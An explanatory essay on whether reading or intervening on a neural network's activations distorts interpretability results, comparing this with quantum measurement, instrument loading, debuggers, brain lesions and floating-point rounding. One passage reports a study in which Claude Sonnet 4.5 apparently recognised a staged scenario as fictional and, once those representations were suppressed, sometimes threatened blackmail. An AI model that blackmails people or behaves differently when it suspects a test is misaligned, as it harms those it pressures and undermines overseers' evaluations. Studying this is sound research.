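# Does measuring a neural network's internal state distort the result? Measurement disturbance in interpretability and its lower limits

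## Reading, changing and distorting: what the question means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers copy out the numbers a network computes between input and output, and they change some of those numbers during a run to see what depends on them. Both are measurements, and in other fields measurements have side effects. An oscilloscope adds a little capacitance to the circuit under test, and a debugger can slow a program just enough that the bug stops appearing. The question is whether reading or changing a network's internal state gives a false picture of how it runs when nobody is measuring it, and whether there is some smallest size or smallest part of an interaction below which no one can trust the result.

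An experiment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) involves both reading and changing a network's internal state. Researchers gave Anthropic's language model, Claude, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude output 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output, but the researchers found a pattern for it among the numbers Claude had computed partway through the run. They needed only a copy of those numbers to find it, and the output stayed 8. They then replaced the "spider" pattern with an equally strong "ant" pattern and let the run continue, which changed the output to 6.

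Reading the model's internal state did not disturb the output, but changing it did, as the researchers intended. They concluded that Claude, when left alone, gets from webs to eight by way of spiders. That conclusion would be false if the 6 came about by a route that the network uses only when it has been altered. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, rules out one such route, in which the "ant" pattern contains some of the "6" pattern and the swap inserts the answer directly. Swapping the animal takes effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer does, which fits a real intermediate step. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The failures are harder to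 interpret, because the model may have reached those answers another way or the swap may have failed to replace the concept.

### What there is to read and to change

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, whether taken singly or as vectors. At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the spider prompt, the residual stream at the last token starts out encoding little more than the word "is". By the final layer it encodes the information used to predict the next token, and a fixed matrix converts it into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. In this example, "8" has the highest logit.

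None of this involves chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about networks, writes a small network as three functions applied in turn:

$$y = f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is the output. The values that $f_1$ and $f_2$ produce are activations, and $a$ is the one from $f_2$. The input determines both activations and the output. Reading $a$ means copying its value without changing what $f_3$ receives. Intervening means giving $f_3$ a different value. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interpretability tool for non-experts, reading shows what a model represents and intervening shows what it uses.

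The classic reading tool is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some property from another model's activations. In the spider case, they would collect activations on many prompts, label each by whether the animal in question is a spider, and fit the probe to the labels. Probes are usually linear. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that without a restriction to simple functions, the exercise becomes trivial because a powerful enough probe could compute the property itself. Anthropic's researchers used a relative of the probe, the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that on average makes the model more likely to output that word now or later.

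A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network trained, without labels, to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to a concept, such as "spider" or "question about a number". The model runs as before if the autoencoder works on a copy of the activation. Some experiments instead replace the original activation with the rewritten one, which introduces errors that can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that made this replacement in GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million directions. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

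Researchers can copy every activation, but they still intervene because activations alone don't show how much a component matters. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) starts from this point and argues that a component's effect on the output has to be estimated by intervening.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe running the model on one prompt and saving its activations, then running it on a second, similar prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one. The researcher compares the resulting logits with those of the two ordinary runs, then repeats the process for the next activation. If the second prompt is the spider prompt, the first might ask how many legs the animal that builds anthills has. If patching the residual stream at some layer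 moves the output from 8 towards 6, that vector carried the information about which animal it was. The method's main attraction is that the patch preserves what the prompts have in common, which here includes being in English and asking for a number of legs.

Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda find the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation also removes everything the activation carried, so a wrong answer afterwards might mean that the model has lost information about the spider, the legs, or the language of the sentence.

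Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ at some strength $\alpha$, turning $h$ into $h + \alpha v$. Anthropic's swap is more delicate. It reads off two numbers $c$ from the activation, the amount of "spider" and the amount of "ant", and exchanges them:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The two columns of $V$ are the lens directions for the two words, and $\sigma$ swaps the entries of $c$. The part of $h$ outside those two directions does not change.

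### Disturbance and distortion

Disturbance is a change in the model's computation caused by measuring it. Distortion is the difference between the measurement's result and what is true of the undisturbed model. Disturbance can cause distortion, but either can occur without the other.

A probe can give a false result even when it reads a perfect copy of the model's internal state and leaves the model unchanged. If spiders always appear with webs in the probe's training data, the probe may learn to detect the word "web" and then report a spider in a sentence about a fly caught in a web. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, describe a subtler error, in which the probe detects something accurately but the researcher draws the wrong conclusion from it. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument could recover the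 word from the ripples, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the pond represents the word.

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and set it several tasks. The pattern for "Spanish" appeared at comparable rates whether Claude had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Reading the activations alone would have suggested that the pattern had the same role in each task. The researchers then replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the one for "French". Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish, so the continuation did not depend on the pattern even though it was present. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) centers on this distinction between information that is observable in activations and information that the model causally uses. Correcting the reading required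 an intervention, so the measurement that disturbs the network least may not always be the safest.

A lens can also miss things. In the same study, swaps of number words mostly failed, and the study offers two possible explanations. Claude may handle small integers by some route outside the lens directions, or those directions may not line up with how it represents them, which would be a fault in the lens.

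Disturbance without distortion is easiest to see in a single layer. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, 3 and 5. Change them to 4 and 4, and it still receives 8. In general, when the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, any added vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ disappears:

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call changes of this sort harmless and extend the idea from one matrix to everything downstream. If the later layers respond only to the sign of an activation, for instance, moving it from 2 to 7 does not affect the output, even if 7 never occurs there in ordinary use. They add that a change is harmless only with respect to a particular claim. In the toy case, the change preserves a claim about the sum but invalidates one about how much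 each of the two activations contributed to it. Distortion therefore depends on what the researcher claims and cannot be determined from the size of the disturbance alone.

Distortion is most troublesome when the intervention seems to have worked. Grant and colleagues construct an example small enough to check by hand, in which three units feed a score and a positive score means class A. They add the average difference between the two classes' activations to the activation for a class-B input, a standard way to test whether that difference is what separates the classes. The score rises from 0 to 0.5 and the decision flips to A, as the hypothesis predicts. But the whole increase comes from the third unit, which is zero on every natural input of either class. The patch has opened a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs, and this can't be seen from the output. The flip disappears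 when the altered activation is moved back into the range of natural class-A activations. Because the example is constructed, it doesn't establish how often real models behave like this, but it does show that getting the predicted output isn't enough to confirm the hypothesis.

### Four meanings of "floor"

If some distortion is unavoidable, there might be a level below which measurement stops being trustworthy, an "observation-corruption floor". That phrase is not an established technical term. *Dmitry's koan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a related idea, that nobody interprets a neural network outright, only at a given scale of precision. That limit concerns how closely an explanation has to match the network. A floor on measurement could mean any of four things, and the answer depends on which is meant.

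The question could be whether merely reading the state changes the result. In the three-function network above it doesn't, because the copy leaves the next function's input as it was. Real software comes close to this. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that inserting a copying step left the output identical to the last bit in most of the places where it was tried, and the exceptions are related to how the software groups its arithmetic when numbers have limited precision.

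A lower limit could also mean the smallest change that still gives a reliable answer. Researchers have a reason to prefer small changes, since large ones can push activations to values that the model never computes on ordinary text. But too small a change may not affect the output at all. In practice, researchers often end up making large changes. Grant and colleagues point to experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got Claude to name Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas by swapping its "Texas" features for "California" ones. When the replacement was not a US state, they needed a stronger push, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism. Stronger swaps also worked more often in the Jacobian lens study. Out of 192 swaps of countries,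 months, animals and number words, 76 gave the expected answer at normal strength and 101 at double strength. These counts alone don't show whether the stronger swaps revealed more of what the model does or just forced the expected answer more often.

Replacing even a small part of a model's state can create a state the model never produces on its own, because the edit can combine values that never occur together. The activations a model computes on ordinary inputs, without intervention, make up its natural distribution, and an altered activation's distance from that distribution is its divergence. The spider swap illustrates the concern. When the researchers built a separate representation of such intermediate concepts, the part along the lens directions typically explained only 10–15% of its variance. After the swap, much of what marks the state as "spider" may therefore remain, with "ant"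 replacing only a small but influential part. Making the edit smaller does not establish whether this mixture falls within Claude's natural distribution.

The last possibility is that a model reacts to being observed, in which case it may be impossible to observe neutrally. A model can react to a test scenario, but not to having its activations copied, because copying adds nothing to the input or to what the later layers receive. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged situation that gave it both a motive and the means for blackmail, and it never attempted any. But patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written a word, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of that kind, it threatened blackmail in some of the runs. Making the measurement smaller would not remove this effect, so "floor" is a poor word for it. The evidence also depends on an ablation, which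 may have revealed how Claude behaves when nothing suggests a test, or may have put the model into a state that no real situation would produce.

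## Measurement disturbance in physics, and how far the comparison holds

The idea that measuring a thing always disturbs it comes from quantum physics. If it applied to neural networks, reading an activation would change the computation no matter how careful the researcher was. "Floor" here means this unavoidable disturbance. Whether such a floor exists depends on exactly what quantum physics forbids, which physicists have argued about since 1927.

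### Heisenberg's microscope

In that year Werner Heisenberg imagined finding an electron's position by shining light on it and looking through a microscope. A microscope can't resolve details much smaller than the wavelength of its light, so a precise measurement needs a very short wavelength, such as that of gamma rays. But light comes in photons, and the shorter the wavelength, the harder each photon knocks the electron. A more precise measurement of the electron's position therefore changes its momentum more.

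The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* gives the improved version from Heisenberg's Chicago lectures of 1930. With light of wavelength $\lambda$ and a lens that accepts light within an angle $\varphi$, the uncertainties in position and momentum are roughly

$$\delta q \sim \frac{\lambda}{\sin\varphi}, \qquad \delta p \sim \frac{h\sin\varphi}{\lambda}$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant. Multiplying the two cancels both the wavelength and the lens and leaves $\delta q\,\delta p \sim h$, so no choice of microscope helps.

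Heisenberg improved the argument because Niels Bohr had objected to the original. A disturbance of known size does no harm, since physicists can subtract it. But they can't determine its size in the same experiment, because the photon could have entered the lens from any direction within the angle $\varphi$. A wider lens gives a sharper image but leaves that direction less certain.

All this was an estimate of orders of magnitude. Later in 1927 Earle Kennard proved the exact inequality that most textbooks now print:

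$$\Delta q\,\Delta p \geq \frac{\hbar}{2}$$

Here $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$, and $\Delta q$ and $\Delta p$ are the standard deviations of position and momentum for a particle in a given quantum state. In 1929 Howard Robertson extended it to any two measurable quantities $A$ and $B$:

$$\Delta A\,\Delta B \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\langle AB - BA\rangle\right|$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the state. Quantum theory represents measurable quantities by operators, which behave like matrices, so $AB$ and $BA$ can differ. For position and momentum the difference is $i\hbar$, which gives Kennard's result. If $AB = BA$, the two quantities commute, the right-hand side is zero, and the restriction disappears.

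Although the microscope illustrates disturbance, neither inequality concerns it. To check Kennard's, a physicist would prepare many particles in the same way, then measure the position of half and the momentum of the other half. No particle undergoes both measurements, so no position measurement can disturb a momentum measurement. The spread still appears because it belongs to the state, and it would remain even if the instruments were perfect.

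### Error against disturbance

A precise version of Heisenberg's claim about instruments took much longer, and there are now two of them. In 2003 Ozawa, in *Universally valid reformulation of the Heisenberg uncertainty principle on noise and disturbance*, defined the error $\epsilon(A)$ as the root-mean-square difference between the instrument's reading and the quantity $A$ before the measurement. The disturbance $\eta(B)$ is the root-mean-square change that the measurement causes in another quantity, $B$. The natural translation of Heisenberg's argument would be that $\epsilon(A)\,\eta(B)$ can never fall below Robertson's bound. Ozawa showed that it can. What does hold for every measurement is a longer inequality:

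$$\epsilon(A)\,\eta(B) + \epsilon(A)\,\sigma(B) + \sigma(A)\,\eta(B) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\langle AB - BA\rangle\right|$$

The two $\sigma$ terms are the spreads of $A$ and $B$ before the measurement. In units where $\hbar = 1$, the right-hand side for position and momentum is 0.5. If the position measurement is perfect, the first two terms vanish and the inequality becomes $\sigma(q)\,\eta(p) \geq 0.5$. For a particle whose position is already spread over 50 units, the disturbance can be as small as 0.01. The product of error and disturbance is then zero, contrary to Heisenberg's argument. Error and disturbance still can't both be zero unless one of the initial spreads is infinite.

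In 2012 a team in Vienna working with neutrons and another in Toronto working with light both reported results that fitted Ozawa's inequality and broke the simpler one. A year later Busch, Lahti and Werner (2013), in *Proof of Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation*, proved that Heisenberg had been right after all:

$$\Delta(Q,Q')\,\Delta(P,P') \geq \frac{\hbar}{2}$$

They changed what the symbols mean. $Q$ is an ideal position measurement, $Q'$ is the real one, and $\Delta(Q,Q')$ is the largest error the device makes when it measures particles whose position is already sharply known. They compare it to a figure a manufacturer might advertise and a testing lab might check. They treat momentum the same way, comparing the momentum readings after the position measurement with those an ideal instrument would have given on the same particles. Both numbers describe the worst case over many possible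 states, so they are properties of the device, whereas Ozawa's numbers describe one device acting on one state.

Ozawa's inequality suggests why both results can be correct. A perfect position measurement must disturb the momentum by at least $0.5/\sigma(q)$. This minimum is 0.01 for the particle spread over 50 units, but it grows without limit as the particle's initial position becomes more definite. The disturbance can therefore be very small for a particular state, even though Busch and colleagues find that the worst case is infinite for a device with no position error.

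Ozawa answered in *Disproving Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation* (2013) with models of position measurement that have zero error and finite disturbance in every state. He thought these models violated Heisenberg's relation under any conceivable definition. Busch, Lahti and Werner replied in *Measurement Uncertainty* (2014) that the two approaches do not contradict each other mathematically, because they start from different definitions. In Physics World's *Uncertainty reigns over Heisenberg's measurement analogy*, Ozawa likens Busch and colleagues' worst case to pointing a microscope at the Moon. Aephraim Steinberg, who led the Toronto experiment, calls what Busch and colleagues measure the "disturbing power" of the apparatus and thinks both questions are interesting. The argument seems to be continuing. Judging by its title, *Proof of Heisenberg's Error-Disturbance Relation for Individual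 Measurements* (2026) claims to prove for single measurements what Busch and colleagues proved for devices.

Interpretability researchers face the same choice of definition. They could report how much an ablation disturbs a model on average across the prompts they tried, or the most it could disturb the model on any prompt. They can infer little about the worst case from a small average.

### Weak measurement and the price of information

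Physicists can also weaken a measurement. Suppose a particle has a quantity $A$ with two possible values, 1 and 2, and an instrument responds with a red or a green light. A strong instrument shows red 98% of the time when the value is 1 and 2% of the time when it is 2. A weak one shows red 55% of the time for 1 and 45% of the time for 2. One flash from the weak instrument gives almost no information about $A$, but it barely disturbs the particle. The Toronto group used weak measurements to learn about photons before the main measurement without disturbing them much.

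Ogo and Hofmann (2026), in *Tight relation between the physical effects of a quantum measurement*, work out the exact exchange rate. They start with a system in which some quantity $B$ has a known value $b$. Quantum theory then fixes the probability $P(a)$ of each value of $A$. After an instrument gives the result $m$, Bayes' rule turns these into updated probabilities $P(a|m)$. Ogo and Hofmann measure how similar the old and new probabilities are with what they call the update fidelity:

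$$F(m) = \left(\sum_a \sqrt{P(a)\,P(a|m)}\right)^2$$

It equals 1 when the result taught the physicist nothing about $A$ and falls as the result becomes more informative. Averaged over all the results the instrument might give, it fixes the probability that $B$ no longer has the value it started with:

$$P(b\ \text{changes}) = 1 - F$$

This is an equality for the gentlest instrument that could supply the information. A clumsier one disturbs more.

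If the values 1 and 2 are equally likely, a perfect measurement of $A$ changes $B$ half the time. The 98% instrument above changes $B$ 36% of the time, and Ogo and Hofmann get the same figure in one of their examples. The same formula gives one time in 400 for the weak instrument.

With 400 flashes from the weak instrument, a physicist would expect about 220 red ones if the value were 1 and about 180 if it were 2. The standard deviation is about 10, so the physicist could tell the two values apart with fair confidence. But if all 400 measurements act on the same particle, the small disturbances add up, and the chance that $B$ has changed rises to about 43%, close to the 50% from a single perfect measurement. The physicist could instead measure each of 400 identically prepared particles once. Each particle would remain almost undisturbed, but the physicist would learn only the average value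 of $A$ across the batch.

So even in quantum physics, the disturbance from a measurement can be arbitrarily close to zero, provided the information gained also approaches zero. The lower limit applies to the disturbance for a given amount of information.

This rule doesn't hold for neural networks. If a researcher thinks an activation is equally likely to stand for "spider" or "ant" and then learns for certain which it is, the update fidelity is 0.5. In a quantum system, some other property would therefore have had a 50% chance of changing. When Anthropic's researchers read the "spider" pattern in Claude, they updated their probabilities without changing the network.

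### Why the limit doesn't carry over

Quantum disturbance is unavoidable because some quantities do not commute and because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. If copying were possible, a physicist could measure the position of one copy and the momentum of another and leave the original undisturbed.

William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, published the proof that copying is impossible in 1982. The core of it takes a few lines. Suppose a machine could copy both of two states, $|a\rangle$ and $|b\rangle$, onto a blank. Their overlap $\langle a|b\rangle$ is a number that measures how hard they are to tell apart: 0 if a measurement can always distinguish them and 1 in size if they are the same state. Quantum evolution never changes an overlap. Before the copying it is $\langle a|b\rangle$, and afterwards, with two copies of each, it is $\langle a|b\rangle^2$.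 So

$$\langle a|b\rangle = \langle a|b\rangle^2$$

and the only solutions are 0 and 1. A machine can copy states that are perfectly distinguishable, and fails for everything in between.

A computer stores an activation as a string of bits, and engineers design memory to make 0 and 1 as distinguishable as possible. The theorem therefore permits copying activations, even though the chip, like all matter, obeys quantum mechanics. Reading does disturb the hardware. In ordinary computer memory, it drains a cell's electric charge, and the chip has to write the bit back immediately. But this preserves the stored number, which is all the next layer receives.

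The commutation premise also fails. Robertson's inequality needs the measured quantities not to commute, but readings of activations do commute, since a researcher who copies two activations gets the same two numbers in either order. Interventions on a network, unlike readings, can depend on their order, which resembles the way quantum operators behave. For example, doubling an activation of 3 and then adding 1 gives 7, while adding 1 and then doubling gives 8. Activations also have their values before anyone reads them, whereas Heisenberg believed that an electron's path comes into being only when someone observes it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a network as "entirely defined by its low-level facts", to make the point that people can know every one of those facts and still not understand the network.

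Bohr's objection to Heisenberg does not apply here either. The photon's disturbance of the electron is a problem because nobody can determine how large it was. Researchers who steer a model choose the vector they add, so they know every entry of it. They can also rerun the same prompt without the vector and see exactly what changed, which is impossible with a single electron. Their conclusion can still be wrong, as in the three-unit example from Grant and colleagues.

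### Has anyone argued for a quantum-style limit?

No one seems to have made a serious argument that reading an ordinary network must disturb it the way measurement disturbs a quantum system. Several papers borrow the vocabulary of quantum measurement to discuss other things. For instance, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that modifying activations or probing circuits "can itself alter the system's behavior", but this is a practical caution that does not depend on any minimum disturbance.

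Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) come closest to the language of physics in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, which cites Heisenberg's 1927 paper. They study whether networks trained to predict physical systems, such as orbiting planets and turbulent gas, have learned the underlying laws. A common test is to fine-tune the network, meaning to train it further, on a task that requires the law. When they repeated an orbital experiment by Vafa and colleagues, they found that fine-tuning had damaged what it was supposed to measure. The later layers discarded quantities that vary over time, such as speed and radius, and came to rely on mass, which stays constant. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe recovered physical quantities with a correlation above 0.90 on unfamiliar cases, but afterward the correlation could fall to about 0.05. In a supernova simulation, fine-tuning instead overstated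 what the networks had originally learned. The original networks predicted the simulation poorly, but they scored high accuracy after fine-tuning because the extra training had supplied what they lacked.

Retraining a model to test it disturbs the model and distorts the result, which is a good reason to distrust such tests. Researchers can avoid this disturbance completely by leaving the weights alone and fitting a simple probe to copies of the activations, but physicists have no comparable way to avoid disturbing an electron.

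An actual uncertainty inequality for networks appears in Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*. They take a model's loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$, the number that measures how wrong it is on an input $x$, and build a wave-like function from it:

$$\psi(x) \propto |\mathcal{L}(x)|\,e^{i\mathcal{L}(x)}$$

Inputs on which the model does badly get more weight. Zhang and colleagues then apply the Robertson-type argument to two operators, one that multiplies by $x$ in a chosen direction and one that differentiates in that direction. These don't commute, since differentiating $x\psi$ gives an extra $\psi$ by the product rule, so the product of the two spreads is at least ½. They use this bound to explain why a model that draws very sharp boundaries between classes is also easy to fool with tiny changes to its input.

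The inequality resembles Kennard's in that it describes how widely two quantities vary across a population, here of inputs. It does not address whether measuring one quantity disturbs the other. For any single input, a researcher can compute both its position along the chosen direction and the gradient of the loss there, to the full precision of the machine.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, do prove a hard limit on what experiments can establish about a network's mechanism, and it is statistical. Their central quantity, $D^*$, is the average amount of information per trial that separates the real mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make the researcher's claim false. If the researcher accepts a probability $\alpha$ of wrongly asserting the claim, the expected number of trials is at least

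$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, that is about 300 trials. The limit applies even to a model whose weights are public, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

When $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues construct two networks, one with feedback between its units and one that is a chain without feedback, that have identical output probabilities for every input at the moment the output is read. Measuring only inputs and outputs at that moment can never tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

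In another example, researchers can't record two of a network's units, and the recordings of the rest depend only on the product of those two units' reliabilities. Reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 produce the same data as 0.5 and 0.64, however long the recording. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by setting one of the hidden units by hand once. In quantum measurement, more interaction causes more disturbance, and a physicist has to trade one against the other. In this network, passive recording limits what researchers can learn, and intervening removes that limit.

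The quantum limits do apply to one kind of network, those whose internal state is held in physical quantum bits. Roll (2026), in *Entanglement as Memory*, trained tiny language models with an internal state of one or two quantum bits to remember whether a sequence began with A or B while irrelevant tokens went by. Roll did the equivalent of activation patching on the two-bit models by splicing the full quantum state from an A run into a B run, and the model switched its answer at every step tested. This was possible because an ordinary laptop simulated the quantum bits and stored their state as a list of numbers. On IBM's quantum processors, each run produces only a few zeros and ones, so Roll needed 1,000 runs of each circuit to estimate the probabilities. A researcher could not read out the state halfway through such a run, keep a copy and let the run continue undisturbed, but could prepare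 the state again by rerunning the circuit, so even there much of the difficulty is the number of extra runs needed.

### Voltmeters, debuggers and brains

Other fields have measurement problems that are closer to those of interpretability, and they lead to predictions that researchers can check.

A voltmeter works by letting a little current through itself, which lowers the voltage it is there to measure. Engineers call this loading. If the circuit has a source resistance $R_s$ of 10 kΩ and the meter a resistance $R_m$ of 1 MΩ, the reading is

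$$V_{\text{read}} = V\,\frac{R_m}{R_m + R_s} = V \times \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}010} \approx 0.990\,V$$

or about 1% low. A meter with ten times the resistance reads about 0.1% low. Better meters keep shrinking the error, and an engineer who knows the two resistances can correct for it. They can even do so without knowing them. If the true voltage is 1 V, one meter reads 0.9901 V, and connecting a second identical meter alongside it lowers the reading to 0.9804 V. The reciprocals of the readings are 1.01 and 1.02, so each meter adds 0.01, and with no meters the reciprocal would be 1.00. Two disturbed readings yield the undisturbed value.

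If this comparison holds for networks, an instrument in the path of the computation will cause an error that researchers can measure and reduce. Replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction causes such an error, which researchers can measure by comparing the model's predictions with and without the replacement. A probe that works on a copy of the activation is like a voltmeter with infinite resistance, which does not disturb the circuit.

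The correction by extrapolation should carry over only where the network responds smoothly. A researcher could add a vector at two strengths and extrapolate to zero, but rounding noise hides the effect of very small changes, and the network's response becomes nonlinear for larger ones. *Mechanistic Tomography* therefore requires an estimate to predict an intervention's effect at the scale where researchers intend to use it. Physicists can compensate for a weak instrument by averaging repeated trials, but averaging doesn't help much here because the same small change to the same prompt gives the same result every time.

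Jason Gait's *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs* (1986) is about bugs that stop appearing under a debugger. A concurrent program does several things at once, and faults can depend on which of them happens first. Suppose two parts of a program each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. Inserting a line to print the counter may slow one part enough that it reads the 6 and correctly writes 7. Gait added delays to faulty programs and found that the delays could hide errors in how their parts coordinated.

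A network's layers run in a fixed order, each starting only after the previous one finishes. Pausing for an hour halfway through the spider prompt, while somebody copies the residual stream, would not change any activations. The comparison therefore predicts no effect from delay within a run, but it does predict problems when a model acts as an agent in an environment that keeps changing during the delay. If copying activations slows the model down, a website may time out, and the model will then be responding to a different input.

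Patching and ablation most closely resemble experiments in neuroscience, where researchers have been silencing and stimulating parts of brains for much longer. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) compared briefly silencing a brain area with permanently destroying it. Rats lost a learned movement pattern when their motor cortex was briefly silenced, but rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed recovered the skill on their own. The loss during silencing therefore does not show that the motor cortex produces the movement. Similarly, silencing an area called Nif in songbirds badly disrupted their song, but birds whose Nif was permanently destroyed recovered their song within days.

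In the birds, the researchers traced the discrepancy to HVC, another area that receives signals from Nif and helps control song. HVC could function without Nif, but not immediately after losing its usual input. Over the following days, its activity returned to normal, and so did the song. Suddenly silencing Nif had disturbed an area the researchers weren't testing, and they would have attributed HVC's function to Nif.

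This is the most worrying comparison for anyone who relies on ablation. It predicts that removing a component will sometimes ruin an ability that doesn't depend on it, because later layers receive an input unlike any they received in training. A network with fixed weights can't readjust over the following days, although later components can partly compensate for a missing one within a single run. The songbird experiment suggests retraining the damaged network briefly to see whether the ability returns. But Internò and colleagues found that retraining can also give a network an ability it never had.

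Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, describe the difficulty geometrically. The patterns of activity that occur naturally in a working brain occupy a small part of the space of possible patterns. If two neurons always fire at the same rate and both are at 3, pushing them to 4 and 4 gives a pattern that the brain might have produced itself. Pushing them to 4 and 2 is a change of the same size, but it creates a pattern that the rest of the brain has never had to deal with, so its effects are hard to interpret.

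For networks, this predicts that the direction of an intervention matters as well as its size. Network researchers can act on this more easily than neuroscientists can, because they can record every unit on as many ordinary inputs as their compute allows, map the natural patterns, and test many altered activations from an identical starting point. Each trial takes only a forward pass, whereas a trial on a brain, as He and colleagues observe, can use up an animal.

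## Reading activations: copies, rounding and batch size

No law of physics prevents a researcher from copying an activation without changing it, but real software may still change it. The floor, meaning the smallest disturbance that reading alone must cause, is zero for the copy itself because the next layer still receives the same numbers.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, came close to directly testing whether measurement changes a model's output. They took a model that chooses among labelled options and overwrote a layer's activations with those same activations, which changed the output by 0.0. But to read the model's attention, they had to replace the routine that computes it with one that exposes its intermediate steps. That replacement shifted the logits by up to 0.00006 across 48 inputs, although the model's answer never changed. The disturbance came from preparing the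 model to be read, and it has to do with how computers round numbers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store activations in floating-point formats, which resemble scientific notation. Each number has an exponent for its scale and a fixed number of mantissa bits for its digits. Three formats are common: bfloat16 has 7 mantissa bits, float16 has 10 and float32 has 23. Between one power of two and the next, a format with $m$ mantissa bits has $2^m$ evenly spaced numbers. The spacing near a number $x$ is therefore

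$$\text{spacing} = \frac{2^{\lfloor \log_2 |x| \rfloor}}{2^m}$$

where the numerator is the largest power of two that does not exceed $|x|$. For 100 that is 64, so in bfloat16 the neighbouring numbers are $64/128 = 0.5$ away. Adding 0.2 to 100 gives 100.2, which rounds back to 100, so the addition changes nothing. In float16, where the spacing is 0.0625, the result is 100.1875. In float32 it is within a hundred-thousandth of the right answer.

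Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the result. If a program adds 0.2 to 100 in bfloat16 and then adds 0.2 again, the result is still 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the result is 100.5, because 100.4 is closer to 100.5 than to 100. A typical activation in a large language model is a sum of thousands of products, and the software adds them in whatever order runs fastest on the chip.

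The fastest order of addition depends on the batch size, the number of inputs that the chip processes together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. With a large batch, each of a graphics chip's many cores can compute a whole sum from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds their partial totals at the end. Both methods add the same numbers, but in a different order.

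The effect is deterministic, so running the same batch twice gives the same bits. But users of a shared server can't control how many other prompts arrive at the same time as theirs, so the results look random to them. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

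### What capturing an activation can change

Reading activations disturbs a model if it forces a different routine, batch size or number format. This happens most often with attention, the step in which a model updates each token's vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens. Researchers often want to see the weights, but fast "fused" routines such as FlashAttention compute the average without storing the full table of weights, so there is nothing to copy. In *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026), for example, the default fused routine returned an empty result, and the researchers had to switch to "eager" attention, which does store the table. The interpretability library *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) requires the same switch, and Dumas notes that eager attention is slower.

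The two kinds of routine give slightly different results. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) compares fused and eager versions of a single layer in which some attention heads had fixed weights. The outputs differed by about 2 parts in 10 million in float32 and by 0.3% in bfloat16. The eager version may well be more accurate. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) found that in bfloat16, FlashAttention deviated from a high-precision reference about ten times as much as ordinary attention did. Switching to eager attention is still a disturbance, because the model people use includes FlashAttention's rounding errors.

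Such differences can change the wording of many answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment that ran Qwen3-8B on 256 maths problems with two fused attention routines. Switching routines changed the wording of 55% of the answers, whereas repeating a run with the same routine changed less than 1% of them. Accuracy was 90.2% with one routine and 92.6% with the other, too small a gap to show that either is better.

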